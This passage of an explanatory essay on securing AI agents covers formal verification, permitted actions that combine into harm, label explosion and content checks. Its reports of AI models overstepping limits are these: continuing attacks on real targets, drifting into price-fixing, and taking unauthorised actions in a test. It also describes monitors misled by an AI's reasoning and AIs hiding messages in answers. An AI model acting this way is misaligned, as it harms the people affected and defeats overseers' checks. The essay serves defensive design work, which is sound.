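Static analysis and proof can both reduce the problem. A scanner can search files for forgotten keys, and a type checker such as TACIT's can stop the AI's own programs from opening connections. A solver can check that a set of firewall rules blocks every route to the bank. Engineers can verify the operating system's kernel, as they did for seL4, but most agents run on Linux. Moon and Varshney note that a Linux flaw that let ordinary programs gain full control went unnoticed for nearly a decade. Each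 of these proofs also depends on an assumption, such as that the firewall rules in the file are the ones in force.

The other safeguards are therefore practical. Operators can block all network traffic by default, keep valuable credentials off the AI's machine, and have people attack the system to look for gaps. They can also hope that the AI behaves well when the boundary fails. In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment. By September it had concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. One model stopped when it realised that its target was real, but in most reruns from the same point it continued the attack. The damage when effect exclusivity fails therefore depends on the AI's alignment, even though Moon and Varshney's guarantee does not.

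### Permitted actions that do harm together

An AI can also do harm using only the actions its interface allows. Suppose a company lets an agent manage its backups under two sensible rules. The agent may pause the daily backup for maintenance, and it may delete any backup more than 30 days old. But if the agent pauses the daily backup for 31 days, every existing backup becomes old enough to delete, and the agent can delete them all without breaking a rule.

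Formal methods handle this case well once someone specifies the bad outcome. A bounded model checker can search for a sequence of permitted actions that leaves no backups, and would return "pause, wait, delete". The developer can then forbid deleting the last backup and prove by induction that at least one always remains. Static analysis can help by listing which tools could affect each other, as Zha and colleagues' system does for tool servers.

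The harm can also be spread over several systems. If a company runs 50 agents, each with its own verified limit of 100 dollars, together they can spend 5,000 dollars. No single dispatcher can detect this, because each has access only to its own payments. The company needs a shared total that every dispatcher must check and a proof that covers simultaneous requests from all of them.

Many harmful combinations involve information, such as reading a confidential file and then sending an ordinary email. Labels like Tether's can prevent this, but once an AI has read ten documents, its next sentence has to carry the labels of all ten. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls the result label explosion. Eventually everything carries every label, and the operator has to block nearly all messages or make exceptions.

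Formal methods are least useful when the harm depends on what the actions mean. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 reasoned its way into price-fixing in a simulated business, although it had earlier described the practice as unethical. A verified gateway could keep every price between 5 and 20 dollars, but a price of 20 dollars could result from high costs or from an illegal agreement with a competitor. To tell which, someone has to read the messages and understand the market.

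Broad permissions make such harm more likely. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which an AI was deliberately given internet access and took a series of unauthorised actions. Besides narrower permissions, the main safeguards are spending and rate limits, delays before irreversible steps, and people or other AIs who review all of the agent's work.

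### What the AI says

A customer-service agent can harm people by wrongly telling them they can't have a refund, without ever calling a tool. Static analysis and proof can do little to prevent this.

Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a rule that a chatbot should never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm can depend on many facts about the person and the world, so the rule requires a very detailed world model. Developers could instead require that the AI never give advice it *believes* to be harmful, but then they need a reliable way to read its beliefs. They could also substitute something measurable, such as a list of forbidden phrases, but a capable AI pursuing another goal may then find harmful advice that avoids them all.

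A developer can prove some properties of what an agent says by restricting its speech as tightly as its payments. If the agent may only choose among approved sentences and fill in amounts from the company's records, a proof can show that every refund it mentions matches the record, but the agent would converse poorly. Checking individual facts in free text is less reliable, because true statements can mislead. Dickson gives the example of real photographs presented out of context.

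Ammann describes an even stricter restriction for cases where an AI might hide a message or a manipulation in its answers. The AI must prove both that its answer is correct and that no other answer is. It can then only give that answer or decline, so its choice conveys at most one bit. With *k* acceptable answers, the limit is log₂(*k* + 1) bits. Even a single whole-dollar payment between $0 and $100 can carry more than six bits, and a page of ordinary text carries thousands. The method could work for some mathematical and engineering problems, but few questions that people ask an assistant have a single correct answer.

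Moon and Varshney recommend statistical methods for assessing content. One tool they cite, C³LLM, estimates how often a language model produces something dangerous over a whole conversation and gives a confidence interval for the estimate. As with random tests of a program, the estimate applies only to conversations like those sampled, and conversations with a manipulative user may be quite different.

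The other safeguards are training, testing for honesty, and monitors that read what the AI writes. Monitors can also be misled. When Anthropic ran new monitors on its incidents, the ones that read the AI's reasoning after the fact missed the most serious case, because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably.

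A designer can at least prevent a deceived monitor from weakening the verified rules. If the gateway carries out an action only when both the rules and the monitor allow it, the monitor can block more actions but can't allow any that the rules forbid. The proof about the rules then holds even if the AI deceives the monitor.
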